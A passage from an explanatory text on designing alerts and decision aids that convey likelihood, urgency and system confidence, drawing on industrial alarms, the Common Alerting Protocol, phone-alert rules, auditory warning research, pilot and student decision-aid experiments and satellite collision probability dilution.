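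The staff were good at identifying days that needed schedule changes, with F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.96 out of 1 across all three versions. F1 falls when people miss correct days or pick wrong ones. However, the system already highlighted these days, so the staff could answer without using the bands. When asked which days had the least certain forecasts of absences, they scored an average of 0.31 with the second version and 0.50 with the third. For the most certain forecasts of care demand, the scores were 0.38 and 0.28. Many participants looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width, even though an explanation was available on the screen.

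Even when they broadly understood the bands, some staff did not see how to use them. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested scheduling spare staff on days when the forecast of absences was uncertain. The staff's average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 out of 7 without the bands to 3.94 with them, and was 4.44 when the system also showed its past performance. The last figure is hard to interpret because everyone saw that version last, after more practice. Lower confidence is not necessarily bad, since confidence was not significantly related to performance. But the bands did not help the staff find the days that needed action, and a direct suggestion such as "absences hard to predict on Friday: consider one extra nurse" might have been more useful.

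### The compressor's 16% in three forms

The compressor's operator may need to see the probability at a glance, pass it on to the next shift and record it in a log:

| Use | Message |
|---|---|
| Glance | ●●●○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○ Bearing fault: SHUT DOWN |
| Handover | "We had a bearing alert at 2:10. There's a small chance of a fault: about 16 in 100 alerts like this are real. That's enough to justify a shutdown, so we stopped the machine." |
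| Log | 14:10 bearing alert. Chance of fault this shift: 16% (95 of 590 earlier alerts true; 95% interval 13–19%). Shutdown threshold 2%. Shutdown ordered 14:11. |

Operators can read a strip of 20 dots with three filled at a glance, because people recognize three dots without counting them. The strip rounds 16% down to 15%, which makes no difference to the decision. A 5% warning would have one filled dot and a 71% alarm would have 14. The strip cannot show a 2% threshold, so the instruction has to appear beside it. Otherwise, an operator might take three filled dots out of 20 as a reason to carry on. Nobody has tested this display on operators.

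Expressing likelihood in words together with a count suits the handover, when one person is speaking and the other may not be looking at the screen. The phrase "small chance" keeps attention on the fault, and the count prevents the listener from assuming a different number.

The log should include the percentage and the records it was based on. An engineer can later collect all the entries marked 16% and check whether inspections found a fault in about 16 of every 100. If the entries used only the word "unlikely", the engineer would first have to work out what each operator had meant by it.

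## Signalling urgency separately from likelihood

A strip of dots can show that a compressor has a 5% chance of a bearing fault, but not that such a fault would do $60,000 of damage a minute. If a display uses one color or "risk level" for both likelihood and urgency, a likely fault that does damage slowly can look the same as an unlikely one that does damage quickly.

Suppose a control room scores each alert from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for urgency, then multiplies the two. The worn pump seal, which will probably fail but slowly, might score 4 for likelihood and 1 for urgency, and the compressor warning might score 1 and 4. Both alerts get a total of 4 and appear in yellow, so the operator could easily deal with the seal first.

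Ranking the alerts by expected cost of delay would avoid this mistake, but that figure doesn't show how long the operator can spend checking each alert. Suppose another machine has a 60% chance of a fault that does $5,000 of damage a minute, and stopping it also costs $20,000. Its expected cost of delay is $3,000 a minute, the same as for the compressor warning. The operator can spend over six minutes checking the compressor but only 2 minutes 40 seconds checking the other machine, because a check is less likely to prevent a needless shutdown when the fault is probable. Operators can use the combined figure to decide which alert to look at first, but the message should still give both the likelihood and the urgency.

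Air traffic controllers often treat a warning that an aircraft is too low as more urgent than a warning that two aircraft are converging, although the low-altitude warning more often needs no action. *Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025) reports that controllers may respond faster to the low-altitude warning. For traffic between airports, one study estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings needed no intervention, compared with 62% of convergence warnings. Some of these warnings were correct, but the controller had already dealt with the problem. The handbook recommends signals that show urgency explicitly, and suggests that the display could also show the system's confidence that the hazard will occur.

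### The Common Alerting Protocol

Public warning systems already have a format that keeps these facts apart. The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) lets an agency write one message and send it to phones, broadcasters and sirens, and automatic sensors can use it too. The standard, OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), requires separate values for urgency, severity and certainty whenever a message describes an event. The sender chooses one value from each column:

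| Urgency | Severity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: act immediately | Extreme: extraordinary threat to life or property | Observed: has happened or is happening |
| Expected: act within the next hour | Severe: significant threat | Likely: above about 50% |
| Future: act in the near future | Moderate: possible threat | Possible: about 50% or less |
| Past: no need to act any more | Minor: minimal or no known threat | Unlikely: about 0% |
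| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The worn seal would be "Future, Minor, Likely" and the compressor warning "Immediate, Severe, Possible", so nobody could confuse them.

The categories are too coarse for many operators' decisions. "Possible" covers both the compressor's 5% warning and a 45% chance of a fault. Severity and certainty also overlap a little, because "Moderate" severity means a "possible" threat, which sounds like a likelihood. The standard describes certainty as confidence in the observation or prediction but defines the middle certainty values as probabilities, so a sender has no standard way to report that a 30% estimate rests on a doubtful sensor. CAP allows extra fields, so a plant could add the exact probability and a note on the sensor.

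OASIS's *Example Practices* (2013) warns against treating "Unknown" as "minimal", since an immediate, extreme threat of unknown certainty may still need a quick response. It also notes that agencies do not use "advisory", "watch" and "warning" consistently across hazards, so a person who knows what a tornado watch means cannot assume that a watch for another hazard implies the same urgency or likelihood.

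### The 50% rule for phone alerts

Separate fields do not help if a rule then demands a high value in every one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *47 C.F.R. § 10.400*, an American phone alert about an imminent threat must meet three conditions:

- urgency of "Immediate" or "Expected";
- severity of "Extreme" or "Severe";
- certainty of "Observed" or "Likely", which the rule defines as a probability above 50%.

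Suppose engineers estimate a 30% chance that a dam above a town will collapse within the hour. The threat passes the first two tests but fails the third. Officials could not send a "Public Safety Message" instead, because the rule allows one only in connection with another alert. They might get around this by describing the event as damage to the dam, which is "Observed" even if collapse is only "Possible". But whether the town was warned would then depend on how an official chose to fill in the form.

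By the cost-loss rule, a 50% threshold makes sense only if a missed event is exactly as bad as a needless alert. A 30% threat justifies an alert if missing it would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless alert (0.7 / 0.3). For a dam above a town, a miss would surely be much worse than that.

The case for a strict threshold is that needless alerts do lasting harm. In the Federal Register's *Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2026), the FCC, which regulates American communications, reports emergency managers' warnings that irrelevant alerts erode trust and lead people to ignore or disable later ones. People can switch off every kind of phone alert except the National Alert, according to the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026). The number of alerts is also growing in some places. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahns’ phones are buzzing with more alerts than ever* (2026)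 reports that agencies in Utah sent nearly twice as many as the year before.

Most of these complaints, though, are about alerts that reach the wrong place rather than alerts about events that don't happen. Art Botterell, a former California emergency official, told the FCC that people rarely object to a warning that is relevant to them. In tests with 37 emergency agencies in 2022, more than two thirds of the phones that could check their own location still showed alerts meant for somewhere else, often because the owner had turned location services off. Better targeting would reduce these alerts without withholding any from people in danger.

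A rough calculation suggests that alert fatigue does not justify withholding the dam alert. Suppose each needless alert makes 1% of recipients switch off alerts for good. The dam alert then has a 70% chance of being needless, which would lose the town 1% of the benefit of all its future alerts, and a 30% chance of giving people time to leave before a collapse. Ignoring the cost of an evacuation, silence would be better only if the future alerts combined were worth more than about 43 warnings of a real dam collapse (0.3 / (0.7 × 0.01)). The 1% is a guess, but the conclusion would hold even if the true figure were several times higher.

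The same argument is weaker for common hazards. If officials sent an alert for every 30% chance of a damaging thunderstorm, seven in ten would be false alarms, and the losses from people switching off would add up. Lowering the threshold would be reasonable only for threats that are both "Immediate" and "Extreme". The rule would need a minimum probability, because CAP's "Possible" would also include a 1% chance.

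TV Technology's *FCC Updates Wireless Emergency Alerts to Enable Silent Alerts* reports that in February 2025 the FCC allowed officials to send phone alerts silently, which gives them a less drastic option than withholding an alert. A silent alert would suit a storm expected in the evening better than a dam that may collapse while people are asleep.

### Alarm priority in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants tend to have the opposite problem, because they set priorities without considering probability at all. EEMUA, an industry association whose guide to alarm systems is widely used, defines alarm priority as "the ranking of alarms by severity and response time". An invented table shows how a plant might apply this:

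| Time to respond | Loss under $10,000 | $10,000–$500,000 | Over $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | Medium | High | High |
| 10–60 minutes | Low | Medium | High |
| Over an hour | Low | Low | Medium |

The compressor fault would have high priority. The cracked storage tank, a $5 million risk that can wait a week, would have medium priority.

Leaving out probability does little harm with a simple alarm, such as one for a high level in a tank, because the instrument has measured the level and is usually right. The omission matters more when a monitor predicts a fault from indirect evidence. The compressor's 71% alarm and 5% warning would both have high priority, rightly, because both justify an immediate shutdown. But in a plant where bearing faults are ten times rarer, the same warning would still have high priority even though it does not justify a shutdown. A few such monitors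 could fill the top priority level with alerts that need no action. According to IOGP, one of the problems at Three Mile Island was that critical alarms did not stand out.

A plant can keep its table and add one step before an alert receives its priority. The designer compares the alert's probability with the threshold for action and moves the alert to a lower level if the probability is below the threshold.

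### How sounds convey urgency

An operator often hears an alert before reading it, so the sound should give some idea of how soon to look. In the late 1980s, researchers at Plymouth in England began to measure which features of a sound make it seem urgent. Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis (1991), in *Improving auditory warning design*, found clear and consistent effects of pitch, speed, rhythm and several other features. To compare the features, the group used Stevens's power law, a formula that relates a physical quantity to how strongly people perceive it:

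perceived urgency = k × O^m

O is the physical quantity, such as the number of pulses per second, and k is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent m determines how strongly perceived urgency depends on O, since doubling O multiplies perceived urgency by 2^m.

Hellier and Edworthy (1989), in *Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, had 12 students rate short bursts of sound from 0 to 100. By their formula for speed, a burst with one pulse a second would score about 32 and a burst with two pulses a second about 49. They later compared speed with pitch, and Russo and Jones (2007), in *Urgency is a Non-monotonic Function of Pulse Rate*, repeated the comparison with 30 listeners and pulses of white noise:

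| Experiment | Feature | Exponent | Effect of doubling it on perceived urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Number of repetitions | 0.69 | +61% |
| 1989 | Speed | 0.61 | +53% |
| 1989 | Length | 0.49 | +40% |
| 1999 | Speed | 1.35 | +155% |
| 1999 | Pitch | 0.37 | +29% |
| 2007 | Speed | 1.10 | +114% |
| 2007 | Pitch | 0.32 | +25% |

Pulse speed is a more practical way to vary urgency than pitch. With the 1999 exponents, a designer could double the perceived urgency by making the pulses 1.7 times as fast, but would have to make the pitch 6.5 times as high to get the same effect. However, Russo and Jones found that urgency stopped rising at about 18 pulses a second, where listeners could no longer hear the pulses separately.

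The exponents for speed differ by a factor of two, so designers should not expect to calculate exact ratings for new sounds. The rating scales may explain some of the difference, because ratings in the first experiment could not go above 100, while Russo and Jones let listeners use any numbers they liked. Predicting which sounds will seem more urgent is easier. In a second paper, *Improving auditory warning design*, Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993) used exponents to predict the order of their sounds, and listeners' rankings matched closely.

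Loudness also increases perceived urgency. Cunningham and McGregor (2020), in *Evaluating use of the Doppler Effect to Enhance Auditory Alerts*, played altered versions of ten real alerts to 100 people, who rated the sounds that grew louder as more urgent. Changes in pitch had much less effect, but they were also smaller. The volume roughly doubled during a clip, while the pitch rose by only 6%, which would add about 2% to perceived urgency by the power law. Loudness is a risky way to convey urgency, however. Cunningham and McGregor cite Edworthy's earlier warning that a very loud alarm can startle people, slowing their reactions, or lead them to silence it before dealing with the problem.

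People respond a little faster to sounds that they find more urgent. In a second experiment by Russo and Jones, nine people doing a tracking task pressed a button when they heard a sound. They took 0.52 seconds to respond to the slowest pulses and 0.39 seconds to respond to pulses at about 17 a second. Other results are mixed. In *Evaluating Warning Sound Urgency With Reaction Times*, Suied, Susini and McAdams (2008) also found faster responses to faster pulses, but they describe an experiment by Haas and Casali in which the gap between pulses affected urgency ratings but not response times. Each pulse in that experiment lasted 0.35 seconds, so people had usually responded before they could hear the rhythm.

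Reacting 0.13 seconds faster might matter to a driver about to hit another car, but it is worth only about $6 to the compressor's operator after a 5% warning. In a control room, the sound is more useful for telling the operator which problem to look at first, which button-pressing experiments do not test.

### Speech and color

A spoken alert can identify the problem while the operator is looking elsewhere. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite evidence from outside aviation that voice alerts shorten response times for the highest-priority alarms. The tone of voice also conveys urgency. In *Perceived Urgency in Speech Warnings*, Weedon, Hellier and colleagues found that people rated the same warning words differently depending on whether the speaker used an urgent, non-urgent or monotone style.

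The U.S. Geological Survey wants phones to read out its earthquake alerts, which always have the same text: "Earthquake! Expect shaking. Drop, Cover, Hold On. Protect yourself now." The alert doesn't need to include a probability, because taking cover unnecessarily does almost no harm and people have no time to consider the likelihood of shaking. The FCC has asked whether speech would still be effective in a crowd where many phones play it at once. Spoken alarms could also be less effective in a control room if several sound together.

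Color works only if the operator is looking at the display, and Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin note that lights and screen messages can be hard to notice in a bright control tower. Color is also easy to misread, because a red light, like the amber signal in Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments, could mean that a fault is certain, serious or urgent. A plant that uses color for urgency should show likelihood another way, such as with a number or a strip of dots.

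### When perceived and actual urgency disagree

*On using psychophysical techniques to achieve urgency mapping in auditory warnings* (Hellier and Edworthy, 1999) calls the match between how urgent a signal seems and how urgent the situation is "urgency mapping". Many systems lack this match. *Modeling the perceived urgency of multitone signals* (Haas and Edworthy, 1995) describes a "serious mismatch" in some environments, and *A psychophysiological evaluation of the perceived urgency of auditory warning signals* (Burt, Bartolome and colleagues) reports pilots' concern that cockpit sounds lack a sense of priority. If the worn seal triggered rapid pulses and the compressor triggered a slow chime, the sounds would draw the operator to the wrong machine.

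Training can partly override a sound's natural urgency. Burt and colleagues found that people ranked the urgency of the same warnings differently once each one stood for a particular situation. Suied and colleagues describe a study by Guillaume and colleagues in which the perceived urgency of some real military aircraft alarms did not follow the order predicted from their acoustics, possibly because the listeners had learned what the alarms meant. A plant that changes a familiar alarm to make it sound more urgent should therefore test the new sound on its own operators, because they may still respond to what the old one meant.

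A sound is poorly suited to conveying several facts at once. Cunningham and McGregor's listeners rated each alert for urgency and importance, and the two ratings correlated at 0.82. Designers cannot count on people to hear "urgent but improbable" in a pattern of beeps. A simpler design bases the sound on the expected harm from delay, so that it signals how soon the operator should look, and puts the likelihood and the time available in the message.

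### A message template

A short message can cover four points: the event, its likelihood, the time left and the first action. These are the entries for four of the earlier examples, with an assumed 10% chance of a collision for the satellite:

| Event | Likelihood | Time left | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor bearing fault (alarm) | 71 in 100 | None: damage grows every minute | Shut down now |
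| Compressor bearing fault (warning) | 5 in 100 | Up to 6 minutes for a check | Shut down now unless a check will fit |
| Satellite collision with debris | 10 in 100 | Until 3 p.m. | Prepare to move the satellite |
| Worn pump seal | 60 in 100 | No deadline: leak costs $500 an hour | Replace after urgent work |

Both compressor alerts should use fast pulses, and the seal alert should use a single slow tone. The satellite alert can start slowly and speed up as the deadline approaches.

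CAP suggests a limit of about 160 characters for a headline, because some devices show only the headline. The compressor warning fits: "Compressor bearing fault: 5 in 100 chance. Damage grows by the minute. Shut down now unless a check will take under 6 minutes." Any statement of the monitor's limits can go on a second line. The alarm should begin with the action: "SHUT DOWN COMPRESSOR NOW. Bearing fault: 71 in 100 chance. No time to check."

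## Showing the system's confidence with each piece of advice

An operator told to "shut down now" may want to know how likely that advice is to be right, which is different from how likely the event is. The compressor's two-level alert means only a 16% chance of a bearing fault, but the advice to shut down can still be almost certain to be right, because the threshold for shutting down is only 2%. A screen that read "Shut down: 16% confidence" would confuse the two probabilities and might lead the operator to ignore good advice.

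A system's confidence in a particular case also differs from its overall reliability, the share of its advice that turns out to be right. Overall reliability, like an average predictive value, can describe individual cases poorly. A system that is right 75% of the time overall might be right 90% of the time in easy cases and 60% in hard ones. Several research groups have therefore tried showing the system's confidence for each case, with mixed results.

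### Pilots and an icing aid

Ice that builds up in flight can make an aircraft stall. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes a simulator test with 27 pilots, 18 of whom had a computer aid for dealing with icing. Correct information from the aid improved their handling of the ice, but incorrect information made them perform worse than the pilots with no aid. The harm was particularly great when the display gave commands.

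In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) suggested that pilots find it hard to decide when to follow a decision aid because they know only its overall reliability. They had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with a decision aid for icing. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

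The confidence display made pilots less likely to accept wrong advice. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that many simply rejected all low-confidence advice, including some that was correct.

The rule made sense in this experiment, because the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. If there are two possible responses and one of them is right, a pilot who always rejects the low-confidence advice will be right in 75% of those cases. But a designer who knew these figures could have programmed the aid to recommend the other response when its confidence was low, or to give no recommendation. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from pilots correcting a fault in the aid.

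### Students and a vehicle adviser

In the 2024 experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions in which they chose one of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. They had to weigh each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, and allow for conditions such as rain. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle. It was right 75% of the time overall, and more often than not even when its confidence was low. Students had up to 25 seconds to accept the advice or choose the other vehicle, and then learned which was correct.

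For 67 of the students, each recommendation came with a label. "Highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60% of the time, and the researchers explained these figures beforehand. All the students did half of their missions with a basic display and half with one that gave the adviser's reasons. The second display had bar graphs of how the adviser had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account, so an attentive student could notice that it had overlooked the rain. In this table, the last column follows from the other two:

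| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no labels | 85% | 72% | 82% |
| Basic, with labels | 87% | 72% | 83% |
| Reasons, no labels | 91% | 73% | 87% |
| Reasons, with labels | 91% | 73% | 87% |

Showing the reasons improved accuracy, cut the average time for a correct decision from 11.7 to 10.7 seconds, and reduced students' reported workload. The labels had no significant overall effect on any of these measures, or on trust.

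The reasons led students to accept more of the right advice but hardly helped them catch more of the wrong advice, a weakness that matters more if following bad advice is dangerous. The adviser also probably wasn't much use without its reasons. Students had been right about 83% of the time in 20 practice missions without the adviser, though this is not a strict comparison.

The students did pay attention to the labels. They took longer over "somewhat confident" advice (12.0 seconds against 10.3) and were less willing to accept it. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice with that label, compared with 64% when the label was "highly confident". But they also accepted less of the right advice, 87% compared with 91%. For every 100 missions, those rates produce these errors:

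| Label | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat confident" (30 right, 20 wrong) | 3.9 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| "Highly confident" (45 right, 5 wrong) | 4.1 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| Total with labels | 8.0 | 7.0 | 15.0 |
| Total without labels | 9.0 | 6.8 | 15.8 |

The labels changed how readily students agreed with the advice, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Extra suspicion leads people to reject some good advice along with some bad.

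Students were probably too suspicious of the "highly confident" advice. Accepting all of it without looking would have led to 5 wrong decisions instead of 5.9, and would have saved about ten seconds each time. However, students could not have used the time saved on easy missions for harder ones, because each mission had its own 25-second limit.

### How a label can reduce errors

A confidence label is more useful if the operator can check only some of the advice. Suppose that an operator receives 100 recommendations with the same mix of labels, has time to check 50 of them, and always finds the right answer by checking. The number of errors depends on what the operator does with the labels:

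| Operator's policy | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Reject all "somewhat confident" advice | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Check 50 at random, accept the rest | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Check all "somewhat confident" advice, accept the rest | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Rejecting all the doubtful advice, as many of the icing pilots did, is worse here than ignoring the labels, because the doubtful advice is still right 60% of the time. Using the labels to choose what to check leaves fewer than half as many errors as checking at random.

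A confidence label can help even an operator who doesn't check the advice, if its levels fall on opposite sides of the point at which the operator should stop following the advice. With two options and equally serious errors, that point is 50%. The icing aid's levels, 25% and 89%, were on opposite sides of it. The vehicle adviser's levels, 60% and 90%, were both above it, so a student with no other evidence should have accepted the advice under either label.

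The paper on the vehicle experiment offers a related explanation for its result. Earlier experiments that found a benefit from likelihood alarms, including those in Berlin, gave participants a second task to do at the same time. People with less time to verify advice may depend more on a label to tell them where to look. A second task doesn't guarantee a benefit, since Wickens and Colcombe's pilots had one and a third alert level did not generally help them.

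The researchers had also expected the label and the reasons to work together, because low confidence would prompt students to study the graphs more closely. They found no sign of this. When the system was "somewhat confident", students rejected 74% of its wrong recommendations with the basic display and 75% with the reasons.

Telling people to check more carefully may not help either. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) describes another experiment with uncrewed vehicles, in which participants whose trust was inappropriate were told to take their time and check the display carefully. The instruction did not improve their accuracy, but showing the adviser's reasons did. This may be because a general reminder doesn't help people find the particular error in a recommendation.

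### Ratings that people hardly used

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested a confidence scale finer than two levels. Participants had to say whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. The more common color made up about 52% of each image. An automated aid with 93% reliability gave its answer first. In one experiment it added a rating of the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14", and in another it gave only the color.

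The rating made no detectable difference. The aid raised participants' sensitivity (how well they could tell the two kinds of image apart) by 0.48 with the rating and 0.55 without it. A third experiment, which awarded points for correct answers, produced a similar gain of 0.58 with the rating.

In all three experiments, participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. They would have done better to copy the aid every time, and better still to copy it only when its rating was above 0.5 and judge the other images by eye. With that rule, they would have been right about 95% of the time and would have had to look carefully at only about 14 images in every 100.

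Participants had little chance of discovering such a rule, because the researchers told them only that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be correct. If the two colors were equally common, a rating of 2.14 meant the aid was 99.8% likely to be right and a rating of 0.2 meant 65%, which nobody could have worked out from the ratings alone.

Clearer formats did not solve the problem, however. Bartlett and McCarley later tested several formats, including a likelihood ratio (such as 39 to 1), a confidence rating, and words with a picture, and found that format made no difference.

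*Leaving money on the table* (2025) suggests that people lose the most when an aid has the most to offer. Its 127 participants did a similar kind of task with aids of different reliability, and they fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They often kept second-guessing the aid when its high confidence should have led them to stop. A designer who worries only about people trusting a system too much could overlook this problem.

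### A continuous display for drivers

A driver in an automated car has a more realistic reason to want a confidence display, because watching the road constantly defeats much of the purpose of automation. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues put 34 people in a driving simulator for a 20-minute motorway journey. The car drove itself at 70 mph while the participants did a visual search task on a tablet.

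One group saw the system's uncertainty shown as an animated heartbeat with a number beside it. The rate ranged from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog, which can interfere with a car's sensors. The screen also turned red for half a second whenever the rate rose. Near the end, in thick fog, the car came up behind a stopped vehicle and signaled the driver to take over with seven seconds left before a collision.

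Drivers with the display took over more safely. At the closest point they were on average 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 for the other group, and they swerved less sharply. They did not react significantly faster, so the advantage probably came from knowing more about the traffic around them before the emergency. In the last 40 seconds before the takeover, when uncertainty was highest, they spent much less time looking at the tablet and much more looking at the road. The other group could see the same fog through the windscreen but did not significantly change where they looked.

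This fits the idea that confidence information is most useful for directing attention, but the drivers with the display solved fewer search tasks, even in clear air, and reported more effort. They spent about 12% of their time before the takeover looking at the heartbeat, and particularly disliked having to watch it for changes. Kunze and colleagues suggest a display that people can follow from the corner of the eye. In a control room, a brief sound when confidence drops might serve the same purpose.

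The experiment cannot show whether drivers needed several levels of uncertainty, because no group received a simple alert to watch the road when the fog thickened. The red flash may have caused much of the effect. The only emergency happened when the display showed maximum uncertainty. If the car had failed in clear air, a slow heartbeat could have made matters worse by keeping the driver's eyes on the tablet. The vehicle experiment gives some reason to expect this, because students caught less of the wrong advice when the adviser was "highly confident".

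### Chance in the world and gaps in the system's knowledge

Low confidence can have two causes. Healthy and faulty bearings sometimes produce the same vibration, which leaves uncertainty however many past readings the monitor has. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. The monitor may also have few records from compressors like this one, which causes epistemic uncertainty. More records would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty, but a different type of measurement, such as temperature, might reduce the aleatoric uncertainty.

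In principle, the operator should respond differently to each source of uncertainty. If the readings are ambiguous, the operator can take a different measurement or act on the odds. If the system lacks data on the machine, the judgment of an operator who has run it for ten years may be more reliable than the system's advice.

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether people make this distinction. They asked 80 people to estimate the prices of 12 American houses each, then showed them an AI system's price range and let them revise their estimates. Half of the participants learned that the range reflected natural variation in prices, and the other half that it reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge. Everyone first had to pass a test on what this meant. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the middle of the AI's range:

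weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at $300,000, sees a range centered on $400,000 and revises the estimate to $375,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.75. People relied on the advice less as the range grew wider, but the stated cause of the uncertainty made no significant difference. Reliance may have fallen faster when the stated cause was a gap in the AI's knowledge (p = 0.08), and an experiment of this size could have missed a modest effect.

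The participants also had little reason to treat the two causes differently. They were not property experts and had only a few facts about each house, so they could not fill a gap in the AI's knowledge. An experienced operator might be able to fill such a gap, but would still have to work out what to do about a label such as "epistemic uncertainty: high". "Few records for this model of compressor" is easier to use because the operator can judge whether they know that compressor better than the system does.

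Too much detail may be unhelpful even to specialists. Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic advice with no, moderate or high levels of information about its uncertainty. They concluded that a moderate level best supports appropriate reliance on the advice. They based this partly on a statistical analysis of how the information affected users' understanding and mental effort, so the study is better evidence for keeping the message short than for any exact amount of detail.

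### When to show confidence

A designer can estimate whether a confidence label is worth including by asking if it would change what the operator does. When the operator can either follow the advice or check it first, the cost-loss rule makes a reliable check worthwhile if:

(1 − confidence) × cost of following wrong advice > cost of the check

Suppose that the compressor has stopped and one of its two bearings is faulty. The monitor recommends which one to open first. Opening the wrong one costs $6,000 in extra downtime, while a $1,000 test identifies the faulty bearing for certain. If half of the recommendations have 90% confidence and half have 60%, the expected costs are:

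| Confidence | Follow the advice | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $600 | $1,000 |
| 60% | $2,400 | $1,000 |
| Only the 75% average is known | $1,500 | $1,000 |

Without labels, the crew should run the test every time, at a cost of $1,000. With labels, they should run it only when confidence is 60%, which lowers the average cost to $800. The labels save nothing if the test costs less than $600, because the crew should then always run it, or more than $2,400, because they should never run it. In either case, the designer can leave the label off the screen and keep the confidence figure in the log.

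All of this depends on the labels being accurate. In the vehicle study, "highly confident" advice was right exactly 90% of the time by design. A real system has no such guarantee, and a language model asked how sure it is may give a figure that doesn't match how often it is right. A plant should therefore check how often past advice was right at each confidence level, just as it checks probabilities. If advice were right 75% of the time under both labels, the crew would run tests on the wrong cases.

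There is also little evidence from real workplaces. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers on matching people's trust to what a system can do and found no field studies. Only eight of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts. Operators who use a system for years may learn what its labels mean, or may stop reading them.

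Given the students' and pilots' behavior, a low-confidence message should include the check instead of leaving the operator to choose between accepting and rejecting the advice. For the compressor crew, the two messages could be:

| Confidence | Message |
|---|---|
| 90% | "Open the front bearing first. 90 in 100 recommendations like this are right." |
| 60% | "Fault is probably in the front bearing, but only 60 in 100 recommendations like this are right. Run the bearing test before opening either one." |

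## Explaining what the system cannot see or judge

A confidence label reflects only the uncertainty that a system can measure. The displayed confidence may not fall when a monitor has lost a sensor, is operating in conditions its designers never tested, or has missed a kind of fault it cannot detect. In satellite collision warnings, for example, a very low probability of collision can mean either that the satellite is safe or that the other object's position is poorly known.

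### How poor tracking lowers a probability

Tracking agencies predict which objects in orbit will pass close to each other and calculate the probability of a collision. Operators typically move a satellite when that probability reaches 1 in 10,000, according to *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, a paper by Hejduk, Snow and Newman from NASA's collision-avoidance program.

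The calculation uses R, the combined radius of the two objects; d, the predicted distance between their centers at the closest point; and σ, the uncertainty in their positions. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction, it has three steps:

1. Draw a plane through the closest point, at right angles to the objects' relative motion. The objects collide if their centers pass within R of each other, which gives a target circle with an area of πR².
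2. Tracking errors spread the possible positions in a bell curve around the predicted one. At the center of the target circle, the height of the curve is exp(−d²/2σ²) / (2πσ²).
3. Multiply the height by the area of the circle:

P ≈ (R²/2σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²)

For two objects with a combined radius of 10 m and a predicted miss distance of 200 m, the result depends heavily on the tracking:

| Position uncertainty (σ) | Probability of collision | What the operator can conclude |
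|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 in 80 billion | The objects will almost certainly miss |
| 141 m | 9 in 10,000 | The risk is high enough to justify a move |
| 2,000 m | 1 in 80,000 | The tracking is too poor to tell |

(The approximation works best when σ is much larger than R. An exact calculation for 30 m gives about 1 in 50 billion, which makes no practical difference.)

The first and last probabilities are both below 1 in 10,000, but only the first is reassuring. As σ grows from 30 m, the bell curve widens until it reaches the target circle, and the probability rises. The probability peaks when σ is d/√2, or 141 m. After that, the curve spreads over a larger area, so less of it lies inside the circle. Specialists call this fall "probability dilution". At 2,000 m, even a predicted direct hit would have a probability of only 1 in 80,000.

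Hejduk and colleagues compare the situation to two cars in a large car park. If you know the cars are at opposite ends, you can be confident they are not side by side. If you know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are still unlikely to be side by side, but you don't know where either one is.

A collision probability of 1 in 80,000 is also much less reassuring a week before an encounter than a day before it. Agencies usually discover an encounter about a week ahead, when the uncertainty is large and the probability is low. As new tracking data arrives, the probability typically rises to a peak and then drops sharply, unless the objects are going to collide.

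### The dispute over diluted probabilities

Balch, Martin and Ferson argue in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (2017) that operators cannot take satellite collision probabilities at face value. If the position uncertainty is ten times the combined size of the two objects, the calculation always gives at least a 99.5% chance of a miss, even if the objects are about to collide. Balch and colleagues call this "false confidence", which occurs when a method gives a false statement a high probability almost regardless of the data.

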